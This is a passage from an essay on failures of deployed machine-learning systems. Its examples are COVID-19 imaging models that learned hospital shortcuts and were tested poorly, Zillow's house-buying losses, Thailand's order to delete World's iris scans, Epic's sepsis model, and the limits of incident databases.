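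Models could also learn where a picture came from. Other researchers removed the lungs from chest X-rays and could still tell which public collection an image belonged to, with an AUC between 0.92 and almost 1. If one hospital supplies most of the infected patients, a model can do well by recognising the hospital. MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021) describes models that picked up on the typeface of a hospital's labels. Driggs's group trained a model that predicted how ill patients were from whether they were lying down.

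Testing on patients from another hospital would have exposed many of these shortcuts, but 47 of the 61 teams tested only on data from their training source. One team believed it had used outside data but had tested on its own training images, because somebody had merged several public collections and issued them under a new name.

This evidence suggests that the cause was bad data combined with weak testing, under time pressure. Career incentives also played a part. Bilal Mateen, a doctor at the Wellcome Trust, a health research charity, told the magazine that academics get no reward for taking a tool from the laboratory to the bedside. RAND's university interviewees similarly tended to count a publication as success. The developers of many of these models may have considered them finished, since the aim was a paper.

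The magazine article's headline also states that none of the tools helped, which goes further than the review. Roberts and colleagues assessed papers rather than the use of the models in hospitals. They showed that nobody had published good enough reasons to use any of the 415 models, but not that the models failed, since they state that excluding a paper for poor documentation was no judgement on its algorithm. A second review, led by the epidemiologist Laure Wynants, covered 232 algorithms for diagnosing patients or predicting how ill they would become. It found none fit for use and two promising enough to test further.

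Some hospitals used such tools anyway. Wynants could not find out which ones. Some doctors told her they weren't allowed to say what software they used because their hospitals had signed nondisclosure agreements with the suppliers.

*“KAIZEN” method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* later described how at least one group got models into use. The research as a whole still had some of its early faults. A later review, *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Detecting COVID-19 Pneumonia on Chest Imaging*, notes that most models were trained on scans collected early in the pandemic, and that many studies did not report how they kept the same patient from appearing in both the training and the test data.

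### Zillow's house purchases

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018. It planned to make small repairs to each house and resell it within a few months. It already published estimated values for almost every American home, and in 2021 it began using them as opening offers on some houses. By its own measurements, half of the estimates for homes that were not on the market were within about 7 percent of the eventual sale price, or $21,000 on a $300,000 house.

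In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. It stopped making new offers in October, blaming a backlog of repairs, and in November it announced that it would close its house-buying business. It reduced the book value of its houses by $304 million, expected to lose at least another $240 million on purchases it had already agreed to, and cut about a quarter of its staff. Rich Barton, the chief executive, told shareholders that house prices were far less predictable than the company had expected.

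An accurate estimate of a house's value does not guarantee a profitable purchase, partly because time passes before the house is resold. Zillow needed to predict what a house would sell for after repairs, and the backlog delayed the sale and made the price harder to forecast. Growth in house prices slowed during the same months, so the company was also exposed to a form of drift.

Second, sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose a model values ten similar houses at $300,000 each, when five are worth $280,000 and five $320,000 because of details missing from the model's data. Its average error is zero. But owners know their houses, so those with the better five refuse, and the company buys only the other five, losing $20,000 on each before repairs. A test on past sales would not reveal this, because those sales include both kinds of house.

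Zillow's own account supports the first explanation. The second follows from how such a business works, but nobody outside the company has the data to say how much it contributed. Zillow also chose to buy three times as many houses as it sold, and a smaller programme with the same model would have lost much less. The estimate may have been as accurate as advertised.

Zillow has stopped buying houses but still publishes its estimates. In 2022 it agreed to refer sellers to its largest competitor, Opendoor, which had kept buying houses and lost about $1.4 billion that year as the market turned. Both companies got into trouble despite using different models, which suggests that the risk of the business mattered as much as Zillow's software.

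### Iris scans in Thailand

Better engineering would not have saved every system. World, formerly Worldcoin, photographs people's irises so that they can later prove online that they are human. The OECD's *Thailand Orders Deletion of 1.2 Million Iris Scans from Worldcoin Project* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Thai authorities shut down World's scanning operation and ordered it to delete the data of 1.2 million people, on the grounds that people had not given sufficient consent. The entry mentions no errors in the scans.

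The evidence here supports a legal cause but no technical one. The operation was already working in production on a large scale, and no test in an MLOps pipeline checks whether people understood what they were agreeing to. A written consent requirement, agreed with a lawyer before the first scan, might have covered this. The mistake was also harder to correct than Google's, because the order covered all the data the operation had gathered, while Google's team could change its procedure clinic by clinic.

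The case fits the pattern in Chappidi and Singh's repository, where organisations typically dropped a system after deployment, over privacy or bias. Collecting the pictures without proper consent would have been just as unlawful if ordinary software had stored them, but the OECD's monitor classed the case as an AI incident because the operation used AI to verify irises.

### Problems at every stage

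These cases went wrong at different points, as did projects in the deployment reports from many industries that Paleyes and colleagues reviewed. They divide the work into four stages, plus some concerns that affect all four, and found difficulties in each. The table lists some of their entries alongside the cases above.

| Stage | Difficulties in Paleyes and colleagues' review | A case with a similar difficulty |
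|---|---|---|
| Data management | At Twitter, different services each held part of the data on a user, and some data existed only in logs | COVID-19 models that used children as the comparison group |
| Model learning | Computing cost, and models too complex for the available equipment | A company's own language model in Chappidi and Singh's survey, which took too many resources to train |
| Model verification | Choosing measures of success, and testing unusual cases | The COVID-19 model that a team tested on its own training images |
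| Model deployment | Connecting the model to other systems, monitoring it and updating it | Slow connections in Thai clinics |
| All stages | Law, ethics, security and users' trust | Iris scans without sufficient consent |

Some of these difficulties can start a data cascade. Software that analyses network traffic, for example, needs training data that labels each piece of traffic with the program that produced it. Paleyes and colleagues cite studies in which the labelling tools were wrong about almost all the traffic from certain programs.

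The review can't show which stage matters most, and Paleyes and colleagues deliberately do not rank the difficulties. It also leaves out the work of deciding what the system should do, which they treat as a separate subject. Practitioners name misunderstandings in that work as the leading cause of failure. Zillow's case is another example of this problem, because a house buyer needs a different number from an estimate of what the house is worth today.

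The reports in the review are biased toward successful deployments, the opposite of the bias in an incident repository. Many are papers in which a team describes one deployment, the obstacles it met and how it overcame them, and teams that never overcame theirs have less to publish. The review is therefore good evidence that these difficulties occur, but weak evidence that they stop projects.

### What single cases can show

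One case is enough to show that a mechanism operates. The Thai clinics show that a model as accurate as a specialist isn't necessarily useful. The Indian programme also had photographs rejected, and it shows that this problem doesn't always make a system fail.

A system can also stay in use while working badly, as Gap's sizing model did. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn staff of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that in an independent test at a large academic hospital, the model raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospital stays and missed two thirds of the patients who had sepsis. Alerts on a random 18 percent of stays would have caught about 18 percent of those patients, so the model did less than twice as well as chance.

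Reported cases can't show how common these failures are, because the share of failures that becomes public is unknown. The repository's 91 abandoned systems could come from a total of 910 if one in ten becomes public, or from 91,000 if one in a thousand does. Comparing how common two causes are is just as hard, because the share that becomes public differs between them.

The share of failures that becomes public depends partly on whether outsiders can see them. Thailand's fisheries department released an app meant to identify fish from pictures. By May 2026, Thairath's *From 'Pa Thong Ko' to 'Goldfish'* (2026) was asking whether to blame the app's mistakes on the AI or the government's management. Anybody with a phone could try the app, and taxpayers had paid for it. A company whose internal tool makes similar mistakes can retire it quietly. Gap's broken sizing model became known only because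 a Gap manager described it at a conference.

Incident databases also count in different units. The AI Incident Database lists the whole review by Roberts and colleagues, with its dozens of models, as one incident (*COVID-19 Detection and Prognostication Models Allegedly Flagged for Methodological Flaws*), while a chatbot insulting one customer can also count as one.

The owners of working systems could fill part of this gap by publishing how those systems perform. Brant and colleagues recommend this for medical devices, and they believe their Indian study was the first large report of this kind on any approved AI product for eye disease. It appeared in 2025, seven years after American regulators cleared the first such product.
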